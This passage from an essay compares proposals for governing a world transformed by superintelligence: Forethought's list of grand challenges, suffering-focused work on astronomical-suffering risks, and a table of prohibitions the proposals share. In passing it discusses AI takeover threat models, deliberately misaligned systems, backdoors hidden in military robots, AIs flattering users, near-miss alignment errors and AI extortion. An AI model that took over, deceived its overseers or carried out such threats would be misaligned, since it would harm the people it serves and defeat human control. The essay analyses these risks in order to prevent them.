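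In his early interviews, MacAskill hoped that different value systems would converge on a common purpose, and saw compromise as a fallback. By 2026, he considered compromise the most promising route. For example, someone who cares mainly about the Earth's biosphere could look after the nearby world while someone who wants as many happy lives as possible settled distant stars, and both might get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups that each wanted every distant star for a different kind of happy life would have much less to trade.

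Trade between moral views also makes blackmail possible. If people who care about animals are willing to pay farmers to close factory farms, somebody could threaten to open the cruellest farm imaginable unless they paid him too. MacAskill calls this his biggest worry about distributing power widely, and thinks much work remains before anyone can design a system that allows such trades without rewarding threats.

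## The grand-challenges inventory

MacAskill's viatopia describes a halfway stage worth aiming for. He and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse had already listed, in March 2025, what might keep society from reaching it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names ten "grand challenges" and describes more than thirty developments under them, the longest list in any of these proposals. They wrote it to dispute the view that everything depends on alignment because people could use an aligned superintelligence to solve all their other problems.

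### A century in ten years

The paper's premise is that technology will speed up while human thought and politics stay at their current pace. If the century after 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926 and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. The faster pace would have mattered only because thought and politics would not have sped up with it, so MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

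They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers duplicate one another's work. Effort would have to nearly double every year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They conservatively forecast that once AI matches human researchers, AI research effort will grow fivefold each year, or about ten million-fold (5^10) in a decade. Even if slow physical experiments raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, the forecast growth would still exceed it about a thousandfold.

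Some research has to wait for results, and no number of AI scientists can finish a five-year drug trial in a month. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most of the progress could come from fields such as mathematics, computer science and simulated biology. That is plausible, but uneven progress might be more dangerous, because somebody could design a pathogen on a computer years before doctors finished testing a vaccine against it.

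### Takeover, weapons and the concentration of power

AI takeover comes first on the list, but the paper treats it briefly because others have covered it in depth. It adds that some people will misalign a powerful AI on purpose, as the makers of "ChaosGPT" tried to shortly after GPT-4 came out. A reliable alignment method would therefore not be enough unless everyone who could build a dangerous system used it.

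New technology could make war more destructive and more likely. A government might secretly build an insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth, since they would all fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A country that feared its rival was about to complete a missile shield might attack before the shield was finished. Even peaceful industry could do enormous damage. If fusion reactors produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees, regardless of greenhouse gas levels.

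The paper describes four ways in which power could become concentrated. The first is a robot army that never refuses an order. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by Stefan Torges, shows that human refusal still matters, using the example of South Korean commanders who disobeyed orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. A coup could also come from outside the government, for example from a company that hid a backdoor in the military robots it built, or that built its own army.

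The other two routes need no violence. If machines do most of the work, income goes mainly to the owners of capital and land, and everyone else finds it hard to catch up. Small leads could also grow. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and one country starts 10% larger than another. By the time the smaller economy has grown tenfold, the larger one will be eleven times as large as the smaller one. A leading company could buy the best sites for power stations, file patents on a huge scale and build solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear. Few countries have laws against gaining power through wealth in this way, though most forbid coups.

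Value lock-in is the risk that the winners use their power to make their values permanent. Constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy the texts exactly. A regime could copy the values of its AI officials in the same way, and then it would never have to win the loyalty of a new generation. It could also use AI to search surveillance data for dissenters. A believer might alter his own brain so that no argument could change his mind, and then do the same to his children. Bostrom feared that a bad singleton might last indefinitely, and a bad world constitution might too.

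MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that several events with such lasting effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes. His summary of the essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds the first immortal beings to the list. Immortality matters because death has so far ended the rule of even the most secure dictators. A regime also does not need a permanent way to hold power from the start, because a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. MacAskill (2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. For example, a government sure of ten years in power could use that time to find ways to stay for a hundred.

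### Digital minds, space and the rest

AI agents raise practical questions, such as who pays for the damage they do, and the harder moral question of whether they deserve rights. Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious. Commercial pressures will make it difficult to find out, because customers will want companions that seem to have feelings and owners will want workers that deny having any. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if digital people do deserve rights, giving each AI one vote would hand most of the power to whichever AI copied itself fastest.

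In space, a temporary lead could become permanent. On Earth, Russia had better military technology than its neighbours and expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it still benefits from that land. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country to build industry across the solar system could outgrow all others without attacking anyone. Settlement of other star systems might also begin quickly. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10^17 joules, so the Sun emits enough energy in about 14 seconds to accelerate 10 billion probes, one for each galaxy within reach. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrived first could keep them.

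Competition could reward the least careful. A country that skips safety tests may grow faster than one that insists on them, and the cautious country may then lower its own standards. Blackmail could also reward recklessness, since a sufficiently reckless group can convincingly threaten to release a plague that would kill its own members, while a group that cares about their lives cannot. The paper also raises the same concern as Hendrycks and colleagues, that competition will push people to hand over one decision after another to AI.

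"Epistemic disruption" covers AI's effects on how people reason. AI could give anyone the equivalent of an army of skilled lobbyists to argue for a falsehood. People might respond by distrusting every clever argument, including the sound ones. But AI's ability to persuade could also help. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months.

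Abundance is on the list because societies could waste it. It could give each person thousands of AI and robot assistants, or make a few owners extremely rich. It might also make the world safer, since richer societies tend to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars. The last heading, unknown unknowns, covers discoveries nobody can yet imagine. An expert in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would still have missed many of its main problems.

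### Bans, choices and opportunities

The list is much longer than Ord's or Bostrom's, partly because it includes more than things to prevent. The table sorts the ten headings by the main response each requires.

| Challenge | Main response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Prohibition | Releasing a powerful model without testing its alignment |
| Destructive technologies | Prohibition, and a duty to build defences | Secretly building a vast drone army |
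| Concentration of power | Prohibition | A military loyal to one person |
| Value lock-in | Prohibition on making some choices permanent | A treaty that neither side can ever leave |
| AI agents and digital minds | Decision | Whether digital people may own property or vote |
| Space governance | Decision, with a ban until people have made it | How to divide the asteroids |
| Competitive pressures | Agreement between rivals | A shared safety standard |
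| Epistemic disruption | Mostly an opportunity | AI that checks facts and arguments |
| Abundance | Opportunity | Sharing the gains widely |
| Unknown unknowns | General readiness | Institutions that can change their plans quickly |

Some technologies appear under several headings, which makes simple bans hard to write. Unbreakable commitments could tie two countries to a treaty they regret, but could also let them give up biological weapons with confidence that neither would cheat. Surveillance could expose dissidents, but also people planning a coup. A ban would have to cover only particular uses of these technologies.

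MacAskill and Moorhouse propose few firm bans. They are clearest about power. They want society to agree early that no person or tiny group may take complete control of a government, and they want AI systems to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. They would require international consensus before any mission left the solar system. For resources inside it, they consider options ranging from an outright ban on ownership to informal norms. On digital minds, they suggest banning simulations of living people without their consent, and perhaps banning the restart of a saved mind that had objected to it. Sentient systems would have to be able to express their interests and refuse tasks for good reasons.

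The paper does not propose a ban on superintelligence. It favors slowing the period of fastest change, but one of its suggestions for doing so is to speed up research on algorithms now. If developers found the easy improvements early, fewer would remain for AI to discover all at once later. MIRI's draft treaty would outlaw much of that research. Speeding up the research might lower the peak rate of change, but it would also bring the whole period closer, which conflicts with the paper's main concern that people have too little time to prepare.

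### What can wait for aligned AI

The case for concentrating on alignment is that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, making the other challenges irrelevant, while an aligned one can design a better space treaty or theory of digital rights than anyone could today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. For example, they see little point in paying many more people to search for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology and on changing people's preferences until later, because both will probably arrive late.

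We cannot leave a problem for advanced AI to solve if the problem arrives first. For example, someone might seize a country with the help of AI well short of superintelligence. The dictator would then control any later superintelligence, so others could not use it to restore democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before an AI takeover, since AIs could take over more easily with powerful people on their side.

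Preparation also has to start early if the opportunity to act will disappear. Negotiators may agree on new space rules around 2027, and the last major agreement stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Even with good AI advice, replacing a president or a chief executive can take years. Early work can also affect who gets AI advice, how soon they get it, and whether the AI flatters its users or tells them when they are wrong.

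Some bargains may be possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise to share power if it got there first, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of everything. Like Drexler's case for sharing, this assumes that each further gain matters less than the one before. A government that valued every percentage point equally would gain nothing from the deal. The winner would also need a reason to keep its promise, and according to the paper, making such promises credible is very hard.

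*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes a partial case for waiting. An AI alignment researcher wrote it after a week at Forethought, and the group has not endorsed it. The essay proposes an aligned superintelligence that would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and rival superintelligences it could not trust. People with much better AI advisers would then decide whether to create a world government and what constitution to give it. The essay also casts doubt on early bargains. If England had signed a treaty in 1700 giving up its claims in Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way, nobody today would feel bound by it, because the signatories did not understand what they were trading. That kind of ignorance makes a deal less legitimate, even though not knowing who will win may make it fairer.

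A reply to the essay explains why waiting may be harder than it looks. Countries today negotiate knowing that war is the last resort. An AI that forbids war has to enforce some other default when talks fail. On Earth that default could be existing property rights, but nobody owns the stars, so the AI's designers might have to settle part of the question they hoped to postpone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conditions are loose enough that almost every heading requires some work now. A stricter test would include only problems that later people, even with good AI advice, could not fix if work on them were delayed. Preventing coups easily meets this test, and so does preventing an engineered plague, since the deaths could not be reversed. Some of the work on space meets it too. People need to stop anyone from claiming the solar system or launching interstellar probes, but they can decide later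 how to divide the galaxies. They can also settle the final list of digital rights later, but not basic protections for minds that may already exist by then. Most of the work on abundance can wait if power is still widely shared, but otherwise the people who hold power will decide how much to share.

Better tools for reasoning are a special case because officials who had never learned to use AI might ignore them during the months when they mattered most, even though superintelligence could certainly build better fact-checkers than people can. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* therefore recommends that the US government hire more technical experts and simplify its purchasing rules, so that it can adopt AI quickly and safely. By 2026 the gap had begun to close for part of the government. Torges reports that an executive order gives some agencies access to new frontier models up to 30 days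 before other trusted partners. As a result, Congress and the courts may fall behind the agencies they are supposed to check.

### From headings to rules

Forethought's later work turns several of these concerns into rules that lawmakers could adopt. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. He also suggests measuring the period by the amount of computation done, presumably because AI could fit a lot of thinking into one year. Thomas Jefferson similarly wanted every law to expire after 19 years, on the grounds that the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under temporary agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. Forethought's *What projects today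 could most improve a post-AGI world?* notes that the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

Expiry dates suit rules about space and digital rights, where today's governments are likely to make mistakes. They suit a rule against coups less well, because a ruler could escape it just by waiting for it to lapse and blocking its renewal.

MacAskill would also have any new space law make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Few governments are likely to object while such travel seems remote. Inside the solar system, he wants countries to read the existing Outer Space Treaty as clearly forbidding "seizers keepers", the rule that whoever grabs resources first owns them. More recent estimates by Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, which appear in Forethought's *Our research*, suggest that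 a grab might be less decisive than he feared. They see about an 85% chance that growth in space would give the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance of a decisive advantage. A 5% chance of permanent domination still justifies a rule that is easy to adopt now.

Torges deals with the military loyal to one person. He suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one human can command, requiring several people to authorize its use, and restricting where the weapons can operate. Governments would keep complete logs of their use of AI, and software would report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. He also supports training government AI to follow the law, not just instructions, though somebody would have to decide which laws and how certain the AI must be before it refuses an order. He notes that only a Defense Department directive now governs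 American autonomous weapons, and that the government could withdraw it at any time. His rules would bind the government that has to pass them, so he looks for chances to pass them in the annual defence and intelligence bills and after scandals that make legislators want more oversight.

The most ambitious rule comes from Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026). It would require every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent enforcer, and every probe its colony later sent out to carry a copy. Nobody could police distant colonies from Earth, because news of a crime in another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive. The enforcer would remain stronger than anyone else in the colony and would forbid racing to seize resources, endangering the universe, and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Colonists might endanger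 the universe, if physics allows it, by triggering a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The colonists could govern themselves on other matters.

Bostrom suggested giving colonists an inbuilt desire to obey the singleton's laws. Delaney and Taylor would monitor the colonists' factories and computers instead of altering their minds. They concede that this would lock in whatever code the enforcers carried, and that a single bug could affect every colony. Using different designs would reduce that danger but increase the chance that at least one was flawed. If each of ten independent designs had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, that chance would be almost 10%, and one failure might destroy every colony its effects could reach. The enforcers could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had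 carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another, though this would end the protection against suffering. Delaney and Taylor would probably oppose their own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the enforcers would keep to the narrow code.

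## Suffering-focused proposals

Delaney and Taylor's enforcers would stop distant colonies from creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Preventing such suffering is a side issue in most of the other proposals, which are mainly meant to keep humanity alive and free to choose its future. A smaller group of researchers makes it their priority. Much of their work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, and it mostly concerns a far future in which people or AI systems have spread through space. They think the first superintelligences could determine how that future goes.

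An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, counts only suffering several orders of magnitude greater than all present suffering, which excludes today's factory farms. An s-risk can occur in a world that is going well for nearly everyone. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor imagine a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, and humanity would have kept almost all of its potential. But the unhappy beings would outnumber everyone alive today by about a quadrillion to one.

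### Extra weight and absolute priority

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special or overriding importance to preventing suffering, though most allow that other things matter too. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, uses the broader term "downside-focused" for any view that in practice recommends working mainly to make bad things less likely. Someone might hold such a view for purely moral reasons, or partly because they think preventing disasters is easier than building utopias.

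People who give suffering extra weight use an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. At a rate of 10, for example, it takes more than ten units of extreme happiness to justify one unit of extreme suffering. Gloor estimates that a view clearly counts as downside-focused at a rate of 100 or perhaps 1,000. People who give suffering absolute priority have no exchange rate, because they think no amount of happiness could make up for the suffering.

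Gloor illustrates the difference with a flawed paradise, a vast civilization in which 99% of lives are happy and 1% are constant misery. Someone who cares equally about happiness and suffering would consider it close to the best possible future. Someone who gives suffering moderately more weight might consider it about as good as today's world continuing on one planet. Someone who gives suffering a very high weight or absolute priority would consider it much worse than that, because 1% of such a population would endure far more misery than Earth has ever held.

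Many people feel that the worst pain is much stronger than the greatest pleasure, which makes a high exchange rate between happiness and suffering seem natural. Gloor gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that this difference is fundamental to minds. An animal that could make itself blissfully happy at will would stop looking for food, so natural selection had to limit pleasure. It had less need to limit pain, since few animals would choose to torture themselves. If this explanation is right, technology might one day make happiness as intense as agony. Others think that creating even perfect bliss would be less urgent than ending somebody's torment. Gloor sees good grounds for uncertainty, since presumably nobody has experienced either extreme.

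### Indifference, threats and cruelty

The suffering-focused proposals are research agendas and essays, not draft treaties. They describe how vast suffering might come about, so readers have to infer from those descriptions what should be prohibited.

In the simplest mechanism, suffering arises without ill will. Factory farms keep animals in misery because it is the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat, and Baumann thinks future technology could repeat this pattern on a much larger scale. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so AI systems might also learn faster if they could suffer. A superintelligence might simulate enormous numbers of sentient minds to predict how people or rival AIs would behave, and people might run similar simulations for entertainment. Althaus and Gloor argue that an AI with no concern for suffering would create it for even the slightest benefit to its goals.

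Baumann also considers suffering that no powerful agent causes, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets. He finds this less worrying because there is no sign of alien life. But if settlers took Earth's wildlife to thousands of new planets, they would create this kind of suffering as a by-product.

Threats exploit compassion, as in MacAskill's example of a man who threatens to open a cruel farm unless he is paid. A rival could similarly threaten to create billions of suffering minds unless an AI that cares about people gives up its resources. A threat works only if its target believes it, so the rival has a reason to commit itself irrevocably in advance to carrying it out. If the caring AI has committed itself just as firmly to refusing, the rival carries out the threat and both sides lose.

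Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the view that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. AI could make promises more believable, for example by letting others inspect its code, but this would help extortionists as well as honest negotiators. One remedy in the agenda is a surrogate goal, in which an AI commits to responding to threats as if it cared about something else. For example, it might take a threat to smash a worthless statue as seriously as a threat to torture people. A rival would then have no reason to choose the cruel threat, and if negotiations failed, it would only smash a statue. This could work if rivals believed the commitment and the AI did not become easier to extort.

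Some people would cause suffering because they enjoy it. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) discusses rulers such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who appear to have combined manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People with these traits tend to seek power and may be overrepresented among political and business leaders. If such a person became the kind of immortal dictator MacAskill warns of, nobody would be left to restrain their cruelty.

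Althaus and Baumann want better ways to detect dark personality traits in people who seek high office or run major companies. Most existing tests are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever liar can easily fool, so they suggest asking former colleagues as well. They admit that the evidence linking leaders' personalities to dangers such as war is fairly weak. Historians may also be quicker to notice dark traits in rulers who did great harm, which would make the link look stronger than it is. Whoever controlled the screening could use it to exclude opponents.

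Measures against threats may conflict with measures against cruel rulers. A singleton would leave fewer rivals to make threats, but it would remove the outside checks that could restrain a sadist. Clifton's agenda treats the safest distribution of power as an open question.

### Near misses

An almost aligned AI could cause more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with people. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create happy or unhappy creatures for their own sake. But an AI whose goal was to fill the universe with happy people might fill it with severely depressed people if its definition of "happy" was slightly wrong. Brian Tomasik discusses such near misses in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. His most extreme example is an AI that has a perfect description of human values but minimizes them because of a misplaced minus sign.

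Small errors of this kind do happen. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, received an email telling him to change his password. An aide asked whether it was genuine. A colleague meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the attackers got into the account. If he had typed gibberish, he would probably have done no harm.

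In a rough calculation, Tomasik assumes that the future would normally contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering. An AI that opposed suffering could prevent at most that millionth, whereas one with its goal reversed would create the maximum. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering would then do more harm than good if the chance of a reversal were above about one in a million. He calls the calculation simplistic. Developers could make a reversal much less likely by having independent teams specify the goal and compare the results.

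With no alignment research, an AI's goals would probably be far from human values, and with perfect research they would match exactly. The danger of a near miss is greatest somewhere in between, so alignment research might increase that danger before reducing it. It is unclear whether current research has passed the point of greatest danger. But Tomasik is not sure that near misses are worse overall than an AI indifferent to people. An indifferent AI might simulate animals being eaten alive if this taught it something useful, while an AI with roughly human values might at least avoid causing the worst suffering.

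Gloor expects most flawed attempts at alignment to cause about as much suffering as an unaligned AI would, and a few to cause much more. He suggests first building an AI that prevents arms races and accepts correction, without trying to give it a complete account of human values. This resembles the limited AI that would perform a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky has also warned against specifying human values fully in an early system. Abandoning alignment altogether would give up the chance of a compassionate superintelligence, which could avoid most suffering by using fewer simulations or slightly less efficient robots. Sotala and Gloor (2017) name both possibilities in their title, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*.

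The table gives rules that an order might adopt against each danger.

| Outcome to prevent | What the order might forbid | Whom this would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering as a by-product | Creating minds that may suffer for work, research or entertainment | Companies, scientists and AI systems |
| Threats carried out | Threatening to create suffering, or building an AI that cannot withdraw such a threat | Governments, developers and AI systems |
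| A cruel ruler | Sole control of powerful AI, or high office without screening | Leaders and candidates |
| A near miss | Launching an early AI with a complete account of human values that nobody can correct | AI developers |

The rule on minds assumes that somebody can tell which AI systems feel anything. The difficulty of telling also complicates Forethought's proposals for digital rights. These rules would need to last as long as anyone could create suffering minds. The authors say little about who would enforce them. To inspect every computer for suffering minds, an enforcer would need at least as much access as MIRI's inspectors would have.

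### How a weight changes the list

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers vast suffering, extinction and the loss of possible happiness together, partly because measures against one may increase another. In an example with invented numbers, the choice between two world orders depends on how much weight vast suffering gets relative to extinction. Order A leaves a 10% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of vast suffering. Order B adds bans that cut the chance of vast suffering to 0.2% but slow work on defences, which raises the chance of extinction to 12%.

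Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and vast suffering −*w*. Order A has an 89% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of vast suffering, so its expected value is 0.89 − 0.01*w*. Order B has an 87.8% chance of a good future and a 0.2% chance of vast suffering, so its expected value is 0.878 − 0.002*w*. Order B is better if *w* is greater than 1.5.

| Badness of vast suffering (*w*) | Order A | Order B | Better order |
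|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.876 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | Equal |
| 10 | 0.790 | 0.858 | B |
| 100 | −0.110 | 0.678 | B |
| 1,000 | −9.110 | −1.122 | B |

The threshold is low enough that someone with only a mild concern for suffering might accept the extra bans. If the bans raised the chance of extinction to 20%, the threshold for *w* would rise to 11.5. If they raised it by only half a percentage point, order B would be better even for someone who thought vast suffering no worse than extinction, because the chance of a good future would rise.

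The number *w* depends on both the exchange rate and how much suffering the bad future contains. If that future held a fiftieth as much suffering as the good future held happiness, an exchange rate of 100 would make *w* only 2.

If preventing vast suffering has absolute priority, the calculation is unnecessary because only the chance of vast suffering counts. Order B would then be better even if its bans raised the chance of extinction to 90%. In the bottom row of the table, where suffering has a very large but finite weight, both orders are worse than certain extinction, which is worth 0.

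### Survival, AI and space

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for the future. A few tickets lead to a utopia, many to a future with great happiness and some serious suffering, and some to a nightmare. The tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds the buyer's exchange rate, which is the number of units of happiness they think it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. Someone who expects 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering would buy more tickets if their rate were 10, but not if it were 100. Some prominent effective altruists have put the expected ratio at a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor consider far too high given how little anyone knows.

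Ord's first phase would prevent extinction and unrecoverable collapse, but both could look less bad to someone with a high exchange rate. Gloor guesses that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would have an 80–93% chance of only delaying space settlement. The survivors might rebuild with worse values and more hostile governments. He therefore thinks that, from a purely downside-focused perspective, making recovery more likely would probably be harmful if it had no other effects. Preventing the catastrophe is harder to judge, because it makes space settlement more likely but may also make the society that settles space more stable.

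Even if misaligned AI killed everyone, it would probably go on to settle space itself, so someone focused on suffering has good reason to want MIRI's ban on superintelligence. But according to Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), Baumann says in *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) that nobody can realistically halt technological progress. He would try to make moral concern and safety research keep pace with it. A halt might also give more countries time to catch up, so that when it ended, more rivals could threaten one another.

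The newer paper *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence, if aligned with present values, could make society's neglect of suffering permanent, for example by expanding factory farming. It recommends that governments and developers assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep them under responsible human control and cooperate internationally on the basis of compassionate values. Its list of dangers includes unemployment and addictive products, which would not be s-risks by Baumann's definition. The list also includes the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life, so the proposal would forbid an AI from ending suffering by killing everyone.

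The sharpest conflict is over settling space. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, argues that it would probably increase total suffering. MacAskill wants nobody to leave the solar system until there is international agreement, but someone who gave absolute priority to preventing suffering might want that ban to be permanent. Gloor accepts that, on a strongly downside-focused view, a small paradise confined to Earth might be preferable to the risks of trying to build a vast one. But he doubts that a small paradise could last, since preventing harmful evolution for millions of years might take very advanced technology.

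### Why they favour cooperation

These authors firmly oppose trying to make extinction more likely, though someone who took the bottom row of the table literally might try to do so. Gloor says that people with downside-focused values should not increase extinction risks, and Tomasik advises against opposing other people's hopes of spreading into space. Both would work to make a future in space better if it happens.

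Part of their reason is practical, since people who want a long and flourishing future rarely want it to include torture. Both groups can therefore support careful AI development, fewer arms races and concern for beings other than humans. Nearly everyone would gain from removing the one source of misery in an otherwise excellent future, but only a few people would want to prevent that future altogether. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly argues that making powerful AI systems more cooperative would help everyone who cares about the long-term future.

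Gloor also gives reasons that don't depend on what each side can gain. People can doubt their own moral views, and they have duties to respect others' life goals as well as duties to relieve suffering. These reasons are convincing for somebody who gives suffering extra weight, but less so for somebody who gives it absolute priority, because the duty to respect others would have to limit how they may pursue that priority. A rule against sabotage has to bind people even when they are confident that their own values favour sabotage.

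### Objections

The most common objection is that the scenarios are too speculative. A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda saw few plausible routes to vast suffering apart from conflict and threats, because an AI indifferent to people would have no use for their pain. Another replied that if a civilization spanning several galaxies devoted just 0.01% of its resources to nature simulations or very realistic games, it could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. The original commenter then limited the objection to futures in which somebody deliberately creates as much suffering as possible. That concession was sensible, since indifference can do great harm, as it does in factory farming, but the narrower objection still matters when estimating how bad the expected outcome is.

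The supporters also argue that many unlikely routes can add up. Twenty independent routes with a 0.1% chance each would give about a 2% chance that at least one occurs. But the 0.1% would be a guess, and the routes may not be independent, because they may all depend on a cause that never arises. According to Rozas, Baumann puts the chance of an s-risk occurring at no less than 0.1%.

Critics have also questioned the definition. Rozas imagines a universe full of wonderful lives, each including a few minutes of very mild discomfort. If the population were large enough, the total discomfort would be astronomical, and this universe would count as a terrible outcome. Counting only lives that contain more bad than good would avoid that result, though Rozas acknowledges that this also has implications that are hard to accept. It would be simpler for the stabilizing order to forbid only severe suffering,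 which is what most of these authors worry about.

Rozas's most serious objection concerns tiny probabilities. If vast suffering were a trillion times as bad as a good future is good, reducing its chance by one in a billion would be worth 1,000 good futures, so an enforcer could justify almost any ban by pointing to a remote possibility of such suffering. Rozas accepts that philosophers have no good alternative to expected value, but recommends concentrating on smaller and likelier disasters. That advice especially suits an enforcer, because an enforcer that followed it would have to show that a danger was reasonably likely before forbidding anything.

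## Which prohibitions the proposals share

All eight proposals would stop at least some uncontrolled superintelligences, but no other prohibition considered here appears in all eight. Some proposals depend on things that others forbid.

### Earlier comparisons

A 2019 comparison of AI safety "success stories" covered five ways advanced AI might turn out well. In one, an autonomous AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values. In another, a limited AI performs a pivotal act and then waits for instructions. In a third, an AI serves its users' short-term wishes while competing with other AIs. In a fourth, modest AIs improve life while governments hold back anything stronger. In the last, AI research assistants help their owners extend a lead. The comparison rated each story on seven points, including how hard the safety problem is and whether success requires strong global coordination.

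Those ratings show what has to go right, but not what anyone would be forbidden to do, and they leave out deterrence between states. Still, the limited AI that performs a pivotal act scored "high" for reliance on human safety, which means roughly that its owners have to be trustworthy, and Yudkowsky's proposal contains no rule to restrain them.

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues instead sorted AI policies into low, medium and high control, and recommended medium control on all seven of their points. Their high-control options include both a pause in AI development and a national project to win a strategic monopoly. A pause would forbid that project, so two equally strict policies can be incompatible.

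### Ten prohibitions in eight proposals

In the table, "explicit" means that the proposal names something to prevent, even if it doesn't say how. "Implied" means that a rule or aim directed at something else would also prevent it, at least in its most likely form. "Absent" means that the proposal gives no clear reason to stop it. The singleton column follows Bostrom's 2005 note and leaves out Goertzel's Nanny. The defensive stability column follows Drexler and leaves out Buterin, and the existential security column includes the long reflection.

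| Prohibition | Singleton | Pivotal act | Draft treaty | MAIM | Defensive stability | Existential security | Forethought's inventory | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | Implied | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Implied | Explicit | Explicit | Implied |
| Rival AGI projects | Implied | Explicit | Explicit | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
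| One party's monopoly of power | Implied | Absent | Implied | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Implied |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Implied | Absent | Absent | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Absent |
| Great-power arms races | Explicit | Absent | Implied | Absent | Explicit | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Irreversible value lock-in | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied | Absent | Explicit | Explicit | Implied |
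| Races for resources in space | Explicit | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Explicit | Implied |
| Harm to digital minds | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explicit | Explicit |
| Coercive threats | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explicit | Explicit |
| Erosion of human control by competition | Implied | Absent | Absent | Explicit | Absent | Implied | Explicit | Implied |

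Several cells could reasonably be marked differently. Bostrom's objection to extreme inequality amounts to a rule against abusing a monopoly of power, not against having one. A singleton has that monopoly by definition, though a democratic singleton would hold it on behalf of everybody, so the cell is marked "implied".

The draft treaty's articles are about superintelligence and do not mention value lock-in. But Scher and colleagues argue in their commentary that whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might rule permanently, and they suggest that leaders may want to deal with concentrated power before lifting the ban. Banning superintelligence would remove the most likely means of gaining such power. It would not stop companies from gradually handing decisions to existing AI models, so the erosion of human control counts as "absent" from the treaty's prohibitions.

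MAIM is rated "explicit" on weapons of mass destruction, although it would deny them only to terrorists and pariah states. The great powers would keep their nuclear arsenals, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to operate alongside nuclear deterrence. MAIM is also rated "explicit" on the erosion of human control, although the basis for that rating is weak too. Hendrycks and colleagues insist that AI systems must remain under direct human control, but they place this problem in the part of their strategy on competitiveness, which urges countries to adopt AI quickly. MAIM is rated "absent" on rival AGI projects because Hendrycks and colleagues want several responsible states to have powerful AI.

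Drexler wants states to turn the arms race towards defence rather than stop arming. He also expects governments to keep a full range of threats available, despite their "potentially toxic side-effects", so a ban on coercive threats is "absent" from his proposal.

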